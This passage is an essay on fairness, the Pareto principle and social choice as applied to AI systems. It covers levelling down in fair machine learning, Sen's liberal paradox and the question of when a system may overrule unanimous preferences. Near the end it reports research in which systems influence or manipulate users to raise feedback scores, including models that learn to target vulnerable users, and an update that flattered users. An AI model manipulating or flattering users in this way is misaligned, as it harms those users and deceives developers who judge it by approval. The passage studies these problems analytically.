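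Under uncertainty, the Priority View can conflict with the ex ante Pareto criterion. In an example from Parfit, one stranger is at level 10 and another is at 80, but we don't know which is which. We can raise the worse-off person to 20 or the better-off person to 91. If each stranger is equally likely to be the worse-off one, each has an expected level of 50 under the first option and 50.5 under the second. The second is better for both ex ante, but the Priority View favors the first. Parfit defends this choice by arguing that we would help the worse-off person if we knew who it was, and that our ignorance shouldn't change that.

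This defense is less persuasive in another of Parfit's cases, where the strangers are either both at 10 or both at 80. We can promise to raise them both to 20 if they are badly off, or both to 91 if they are well off. Parfit again chooses the first plan. Neither stranger can gain at the other's expense here, so no competing claim could justify a plan with a lower expected payoff for both. Designers who want to give priority to the worse-off have to decide whether to apply it to people's prospects or to their final results, and only applying it to prospects always respects ex ante Pareto improvements.

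A system can also list the efficient outcomes and choose among them by any fairness standard. If the standard is least envy, Ana and Ben end up at (45, 65). Ana envies Ben a little, valuing his share at 10 points more than her own, but no camera is wasted.

### Fairness constraints in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have had much the same dispute about systems that make decisions about many people, such as who gets a loan. A common way to make such a system fair is to impose a *parity constraint*, which requires some rate to be nearly equal across groups. Suppose a lender approves 60% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 50% in another, and a regulator wants the gap to be at most 2 points. Because the constraint limits only the gap, the lender can comply by approving 58% and 56%, or by approving 45% and 43%.

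Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, proved that tightening such a constraint can hurt both groups. They studied support vector machines, which separate cases with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and measured a group's welfare by how many of its members get a favorable decision. They start with the most accurate classifier that keeps the gap within some limit, and assume that the limit affects the result. There is then always a way to tighten the limit that leaves at least one group worse off and neither better off. They also demonstrated these effects on Adult, a standard dataset.

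"Everyone" in this result means two groups. Individuals can still gain when their group loses, because the stricter classifier may approve some people whom the original rejected. The measure also counts every approval as a benefit, even a loan that the borrower can't repay. But the result is still a serious criticism of parity constraints, because they are meant to help groups and making one stricter can leave the disadvantaged group with fewer loans.

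In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) studied definitions of fairness based on cause and effect. One requires a college to admit the same share of each racial group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who wouldn't. Another requires an applicant's chance of admission to stay the same if we imagine changing their race along with everything it has affected, such as their schooling and test scores. Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that policies satisfying such definitions are almost always Pareto-inferior for people who value both graduation and diversity. "Almost always" is a technical term here, meaning that the exceptions make up a negligible part of all possible situations.

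Under one prominent definition of fairness, the college has to give every applicant the same chance of admission. Suppose it has 100 places and 100 applicants from each of two groups, one of which is underrepresented. In each group, half the applicants have a 90% chance of graduating if admitted, and the other half have a 50% chance. A lottery would admit about 50 people from each group, and about 70 of the 100 would graduate. If the college instead took the 51 strongest applicants from the underrepresented group and the 49 strongest from the other, about 90 would graduate, and the class would be slightly more diverse.

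The lottery is Pareto-inferior for anyone who judges admissions by these two results, however they weigh one against the other. It isn't Pareto-inferior for the applicants, because the weaker ones have an even chance of admission under the lottery and almost none under the alternative. When the number of places is fixed and every applicant wants one, no policy that fills them all can be Pareto-inferior for the applicants. The theorem also doesn't apply to people who think it's wrong in itself for race to affect an applicant's chances. It's a strong argument against using these definitions to get more graduates and more diversity, but a weak one against wanting a fair procedure for its own sake.

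In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue that levelling down is a general problem in fair machine learning. Many methods achieve parity by making a system work less well for every group, or by lowering its performance for the better-served groups to match the worst-served. They call this "strict egalitarianism by default", because developers who measure fairness only by the gaps between groups act as if only equality mattered. They recommend looking at the harm each group suffers instead.

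Later work found similar effects outside the laboratory. Under a legal settlement over discrimination in ad delivery, Meta adopted a system called VRS to reduce disparities in who sees ads for opportunities such as jobs and housing. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports tests with real ads. VRS reduced the disparities measured under the settlement, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads. The settlement's targets don't prevent this, because a company can meet them by showing the ads less often to the group that used to see them more. Earlier simulations had suggested preventing it by requiring that the ads' total views not fall. Other advertisers may have gained from the change, so it may not be Pareto-inferior once we count them, though their gain doesn't help a job seeker who no longer sees a job ad.

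Some researchers have responded by changing what developers measure. *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025) proposes comparing how much each group gains from a system's decisions. In one of its examples, a lender approves loans at the same rate for two groups that are otherwise alike, but one group receives much less credit in total. Comparing approval rates would not show this difference. But measuring gains doesn't by itself rule out levelling down, because a developer can also equalize gains by reducing the larger one.

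*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) offers a way to rule out outcomes that are worse for some and better for no one. A developer could require equal expected utility across groups, on condition that no group ends up worse off than it would be without any fairness requirement. (The text has "better off" where the argument needs "worse off".) This prevents levelling down, but developers can meet both requirements only if they can raise the worse-off group to the other group's level. If they can't, they have to relax one requirement. A developer who keeps the condition can still raise the worse-off group as far as possible, but may have to leave some of the gap.

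### Trust, law and pressure for improvement

Suppose a system that reads medical scans finds 95% of cancers in one group of patients and 85% in another, and its developers don't yet know how to improve it for the second group. They could make the system equally accurate for both groups by lowering the first group's rate to 85%. If the first group has 1,000 cancers a year, the system would miss 100 more of them. Mittelstadt and his coauthors found that researchers don't do the measurement and analysis needed to justify a loss like this.

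The usual defenses of such a change appeal to the effects of equality, so they don't depend on Temkin being right that equality is valuable in itself. If these defenses succeed, the change benefits someone after all.

One defense of levelling down is that people won't trust a system that works better for others. Suppose the second group also has 1,000 cancers a year, and equal accuracy persuades another 10% of these patients to have a scan. The system would then find 85 more cancers in that group and 100 fewer in the first. This is a trade between the groups, which a hospital can weigh like any other, and no longer levelling down, since the second group gains. But the developers would need evidence that the extra patients would come, and patients in both groups might trust the system less if they learned that its developers had made it worse on purpose. Offering the second group an additional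 reading by a doctor would probably increase trust more, and it would also find more cancers.

The appeal to legal equality is strongest where unequal treatment is itself an insult. If a city gives one group of citizens a separate and better entrance to a public building, closing that entrance may benefit the others even though their own entrance stays the same, because the city no longer treats them as inferior. Parfit similarly says that the demand for equality is most plausible when it concerns legal and political equality, privileges and status. The appeal is weaker when a gap in accuracy comes from a shortage of training data rather than a decision to favor one group. Lawmakers also can't rely on a legal limit on gaps to help the disadvantaged group, as the Meta settlement shows, but they could add a minimum standard of accuracy for every group.

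Finally, levelling down might lead to better systems later. If the scanner works badly for everyone, the better-served and perhaps more influential group has a reason to demand improvements, and developers can't sell the product based on its results for that group alone. This could justify a temporary loss if the developers can fix the problem and the pressure makes them do it sooner. But the loss would harm patients whose cancers the system misses in the meantime, and they can't fix the system. A regulator could instead pressure the developers directly, for example with a fine that grows each month until the system finds 95% of cancers in both groups.

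## Should a system ever overrule what everyone prefers?

Respecting people's rights can also lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than an available alternative. Amartya Sen proved this in 1970 with an example about *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that many people then considered indecent. Another reason for overruling people is that they may all prefer something that is bad for them, and an AI system may have taught them to prefer it.

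### Two people and one book

There is only one copy of a book, and Prude, Lewd or no one can read it. Prude thinks nobody should read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would prefer that Prude had to.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | no one reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | no one reads |

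Suppose each has the right to decide whether he himself reads the book, and a planner must rank the three outcomes.

1. "Lewd reads" and "no one reads" differ only in what Lewd does. He prefers to read, so the planner must rank "Lewd reads" higher.
2. "No one reads" and "Prude reads" differ only in what Prude does. He prefers not to read, so the planner must rank "no one reads" higher.
3. Both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so unanimity requires the planner to rank "Prude reads" higher.

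These rankings form a circle, so whichever outcome the planner picks, another ranks above it. If the planner respects both rights, only "Lewd reads" is left, and it is Pareto-inferior to "Prude reads".

The problem isn't limited to this example. Suppose Ana has the right to decide between a and b, and Ben between c and d. Ana ranks the four options d, a, b, c, and Ben ranks them b, c, d, a. Ana uses her right to put a above b, and Ben uses his to put c above d. Both prefer b to c and d to a, so the group's ranking is circular, with a above b, b above c, c above d and d above a. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general theorem that no rule can accept every combination of rankings, avoid such circles, respect unanimity and let at least two people each decide between at least one pair of options.

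According to Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule, though he granted that there is "something very central" in the idea that a community can't reject what all its members prefer.

Two early critics, Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham, blamed Sen's account of liberty. They thought liberalism does not generally support an individual's choice when it affects other people's welfare, and Lewd's reading clearly upsets Prude. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1971) answered that on this view people are free to do something only if nobody objects. Liberalism would then never conflict with unanimity, because it would require nothing more. Sen's reply seems right, since people mostly need a right to read a book when someone else wants to stop them.

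### Replies to Sen

In 1974 Allan Gibbard proposed that people should be able to give up their rights, which Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, calls making rights alienable. If Prude uses his right not to read the book, Lewd will read it, which is Prude's worst outcome. Prude does better by waiving that right and reading the book in return for Lewd's promise not to. Lewd is very happy with this outcome, which is efficient.

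A deal like this is hard to enforce, because once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather not read it. Prude uses his right when he waives it by signing an agreement, but a system that predicts he would sign and then orders him to read takes the decision away from him.

Robert Nozick gave a different answer, which Mezzetti quotes. In his view, people settle some features of the world by exercising their rights, and society chooses only among the possibilities that remain. The rights themselves don't rank outcomes. Once Prude leaves the book and Lewd takes it, a planner has nothing left to rank.

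Later writers developed this idea with *game forms*, which list what each person may do and what happens after each combination of actions. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) argued that game forms fit our ordinary idea of a right better than Sen's definition does. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, retell their example, in which two people, here called Ana and Ben, each choose a white or a blue shirt.

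| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | both white | both blue | only Ben in blue | only Ana in blue |
| Ben | only Ben in blue | only Ana in blue | both white | both blue |

Ana and Ben don't know each other's preferences, so each avoids the shirt that could lead to their worst outcome, and both wear white. With Ana in white, Ben would rather be in blue. If he has the right to decide between those two outcomes, Sen's definition implies that society has violated that right. But Ben picked his own shirt and nobody interfered, so it's hard to see how his right was violated.

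Game forms have their own weaknesses. Pattanaik and Xu point out that an employer may fire a worker, but not because of the worker's religion. A list of permitted actions that ignores people's reasons can't express this. Someone also has to decide what the list permits. *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) gives the example of a smoker who claims a right to smoke in a public place and a non-smoker there who claims a right to clean air. Sen similarly said in 1992 that we must examine what a game form contains and why.

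Game forms also do not remove the conflict with efficiency. Lewd still ends up with the book, although both men would rather Prude had it. Gotoh and colleagues note that the writers who developed this approach never claimed that it resolved this conflict.

Sen suggested ignoring some preferences. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, reconstructs the proposal, in which a "liberal" person asks society to count only those of his preferences that fit with other people's choices about their own affairs. The two men's choices about their own reading rank the outcomes, from best to worst, as "Lewd reads", "no one reads", "Prude reads". If Lewd is a liberal, his preference for "Prude reads" over "Lewd reads" doesn't count, because it conflicts with this ranking. The preference for "Prude reads" is then no longer unanimous, and Lewd gets the book.

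One liberal is enough to break unanimity, however large the society. But the proposal relies on that person agreeing to have their meddlesome preferences ignored. If nobody volunteers, a planner who ignores such preferences overrules everyone who holds them.

For a matter as personal as reading, it is probably best to let people decide for themselves and leave them free to make deals. Lewd and Prude may then miss a Pareto improvement, but neither was entitled to it, because it depends on what the other reads.

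### Can one AI be aligned with everyone?

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies Sen's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback and concludes that no system trained this way can respect every user's private preferences. Mishra also concludes that each such system will be misaligned with every user in some way, and recommends that developers build narrower systems for particular groups.

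In Mishra's example, two annotators rank three statements about a political party. Annotator A ranks them "it's complicated", "it is fascist", "it is not fascist". Annotator B ranks them "it is not fascist", "it's complicated", "it is fascist". Mishra lets B decide between "it's complicated" and "it is fascist", and between "it is not fascist" and "it's complicated". This produces the order "it is not fascist", "it's complicated", "it is fascist", which Mishra considers inconsistent with the Pareto principle.

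There is no inconsistency. The annotators agree only that "complicated" is better than "fascist", and the order respects that. "Not fascist" is B's favorite, so it is Pareto-efficient. Letting A choose between "complicated" and "fascist" would give the same result. Sen's circle would arise only if B ranked "fascist" first, "not fascist" second and "complicated" last, which would be strange for someone who wants to defend the party.

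Even with a better example, the conclusion wouldn't follow from Sen's theorem. The theorem is still valid, but it shows that a rule will fail for some combination of preferences, not for every group of users. If people don't care how a chatbot talks to others, the conflict need not arise. A developer could also respect everyone's private choices and accept that the result will sometimes be Pareto-inferior.

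Treating a chatbot's answers as private matters raises a further problem. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) notes that Sen's condition makes sense for personal choices, such as the color of one's wallpaper. Applied to state surveillance, it would make at least two people dictators over some aspect of the policy. If a chatbot must give everyone the same statement about a party, the choice is more like surveillance policy, and neither annotator has a right to make it alone. If the answer or its tone can vary by user, the choice is more like wallpaper, but then a single model can give different users what they want.

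Building narrower systems wouldn't avoid the problem either, because two people are enough to produce the circle. Mishra's other recommendations, which don't depend on Sen's theorem, are that developers should say how they combine annotators' judgments and worry about who the annotators are. Mishra reports that about half of OpenAI's annotators were from the Philippines or Bangladesh, probably because labor there is cheap.

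### When preferences are a poor guide

Lewd and Prude know what they want, but in other cases everyone may prefer an outcome for a reason that makes the preference a poor guide to what is good for them.

The simplest reason to overrule a unanimous preference is that everyone has made the same mistake. Suppose all the residents of a town want the waterworks to stop adding chlorine because they have read a false report that it causes blindness. Comparing people's beliefs can reveal a problem when they agree on a plan only because their forecasts conflict, but these residents all believe the same false report, so someone has to check it.

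John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up people's utilities, wanted to count only what he called their true preferences. In 1977 he defined these as the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. The residents' true preference is presumably for clean water. This is a sensible account of how people can be mistaken about what they want. But a system can't observe true preferences, so it has to predict them, and some of its predictions will be wrong.

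People may also have stopped wanting what they can't have. The philosopher Jon Elster called such preferences *adaptive* and compared them to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes out of his reach are sour. Sen was more concerned with people who adapt to severe deprivation. He cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Sen took the widows' answers as a sign that they had learned to expect little rather than that they were healthy. A system that divided medical care according to such answers would send nearly all of it to the men, and the widows might not object.

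Not all adaptation is a defect, however. Someone who can no longer run may come to love chess, and it would be insulting to treat that as a sign that something is wrong. Elster's distinction depends on how the preference formed, which an AI system usually can't see. The system can sometimes test the preference by making the missing option available and asking people again after they have tried it.

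Harsanyi also excluded *antisocial* preferences, such as those from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He thought our duty to satisfy other people's preferences comes from goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another.

Excluding these preferences matters most for a system that adds up utilities. Chang discusses Bernard Williams's example of a majority so prejudiced that it finds the mere presence of a minority disagreeable. If the majority is large enough, removing the minority could raise total utility. R. M. Hare replied that real prejudice is never intense enough for this. Chang answers that, even if the prejudice is no more intense, adding enough prejudiced people would tip the total in their favor.

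Requiring unanimity is safer when a majority is malicious, because the minority would object. But if everyone is malicious, they may all prefer an outcome because it hurts the others. Suppose Ana and Ben each value a good office at 10 and get 15 from seeing the other in a bad one. Each gets 10 if both offices are good and 15 if both are bad, so two good offices are Pareto-inferior. If the system ignores the pleasure each takes in the other's misfortune, each gets 10 from two good offices and 0 from two bad ones, so the good offices win.

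To apply this remedy, the system has to know why people want what they want. For example, Ana may want Ben in a smaller office because he holds loud meetings in the large one. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024) argue that AI researchers too often treat preferences as basic, when people construct them from reasons and values. They also doubt that a system can work out people's mistakes from behavior alone. They cite Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that even favoring simple explanations doesn't rule out absurd ones, such as the theory that people always try to get what they like least. A system that corrects mistakes therefore needs some prior view of what counts as a mistake.

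### Agreement that a system can produce

An ordinary voting rule only counts preferences. A chatbot or a news feed also interacts with people, sometimes for hours a day, so it can improve its score by changing what they want.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see any, but if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he will want to see them all the time. The system's score at each step reflects what Bob thinks at that moment. It loses 100 points for the first conspiracy theory and gains 100 for each later one. If there are more than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him.

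Suppose a system did this to all its users. Before the change, everyone would prefer the old feed, so the new one would be Pareto-inferior. Afterwards, the ranking would be reversed. A developer who surveyed users only after the change would find that they all thought the system had improved.

The developer could instead judge the system by what users wanted at the start. This would protect Bob if he began with no interest in conspiracies, but if he began as a conspiracy theorist, the system would try to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that learns its user's preferences at the outset. If the user approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

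A third approach would treat Bob's earlier and later selves as two people and make only the changes both would accept. This resembles accepting only Pareto improvements, and it can block almost every change for the same reason. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change. Each one either rewarded some objectionable influence or was so cautious that the system could not act in many situations.

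We can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is objectionable. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that Bob dreads at first and later loves, the scores are the same, but the system has acted like a good teacher. We have to judge how the system changed his mind, for example whether it deceived him and whether he could have stopped.

Later evidence suggests that the problem isn't only theoretical. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating the others normally. A developer who tested such a model on a small panel would probably miss this, because everyone on the panel might be happy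 with it.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that people who tried the update before release had seemed to like it. The episode shows that a developer can make a system worse by following its users' approval, though it doesn't show that the model changed anyone's lasting preferences.

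### People nobody asked

Sometimes "everyone" means only the people whose preferences the system collected. Suppose a navigation app finds a shortcut through a quiet street. All 10,000 drivers who use it save two minutes and prefer the new route. The 40 households on the street get the noise and fumes, but the app has never collected their preferences.

If the app's developer rejects the shortcut, it overrules all the users but not everyone affected. Counting more people can break a unanimous preference but can't create one, because a preference shared by everyone affected is also shared by the users. So agreement among users can't show that a change harms nobody.

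Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit distinguish *direct alignment*, in which an AI system serves its operator or owner, from *social alignment*, in which it serves society. Reddy, in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, summarizes their example of a social network whose owner wants to maximize user engagement. An AI system could pursue this goal faithfully while making politics more polarized. Users might enjoy the network, but the polarization would also harm people who have never used it.

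A developer can rarely ask everyone affected, and the households might not know why traffic has increased. The developer could estimate their losses or consult the town council, but once the group includes the households, there is no unanimous preference to follow or overrule. The developer then has to weigh the drivers' gains against the households' losses, and the Pareto criterion gives no guidance on how to do that.

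### The case against overruling people

Even if everyone counts and everyone is mistaken, an AI system shouldn't necessarily overrule them. To do so, it would need its own standard of what is good for them, which would come from whoever built or trained it. The waterworks could appeal to medical evidence about chlorine, but a system that thinks a whole town is wrong about how to spend its evenings has much less evidence to appeal to.

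Errors would also be hard to detect in a system that overrules what everyone prefers. When a system tries to give people what they want and fails, they complain, and the developers can fix it. But people will complain about being overruled whether the system is right or wrong, so their complaints don't show whether it has made a mistake. If the system has already decided that their preferences are defective, it can dismiss the complaints as more evidence of the defect.

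Even a fairly accurate system could be wrong most of the times it overrules people. Suppose people agree on 1,000 choices, of which 50 are bad for all of them. The system correctly identifies 90% of the bad choices but also classifies 10% of the good ones as bad. It will overrule 45 bad choices and 95 good ones, so only about a third of its interventions will be right. That might be acceptable if each bad choice were a disaster and overruling a good one did little harm, but it would be a poor record for a system that chose people's careers.

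Milder measures than overruling people often achieve most of the benefit. The system can tell the residents that the report about chlorine is false, or delay an irreversible decision and ask them again in a month. It can also refuse to help without forcing an alternative on anyone. If people still agree after hearing the evidence and having time to think, they are less likely to be misinformed.

People can also ask a system in advance to resist them. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it at least applies a standard that Alice chose. But she may have changed her mind for good reasons, so she needs a way to cancel the instruction, perhaps after waiting a day.

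Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend this idea to groups. They want AI systems to follow standards suited to their roles, such as that of a good assistant, and they want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate and agree on its standards. A homework tutor could then refuse to write a student's essay, even if the student, parents and teacher all wanted to finish for the evening, because they had agreed beforehand on what a tutor is for. They could also change the rule later to correct its mistakes.

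This still relies on agreement, but about general rules instead of particular outcomes. People may judge a rule more calmly than a choice they face in the moment. But they can also be misinformed about rules, and a system that can persuade them to like its answers may also be able to persuade them to change its rules.
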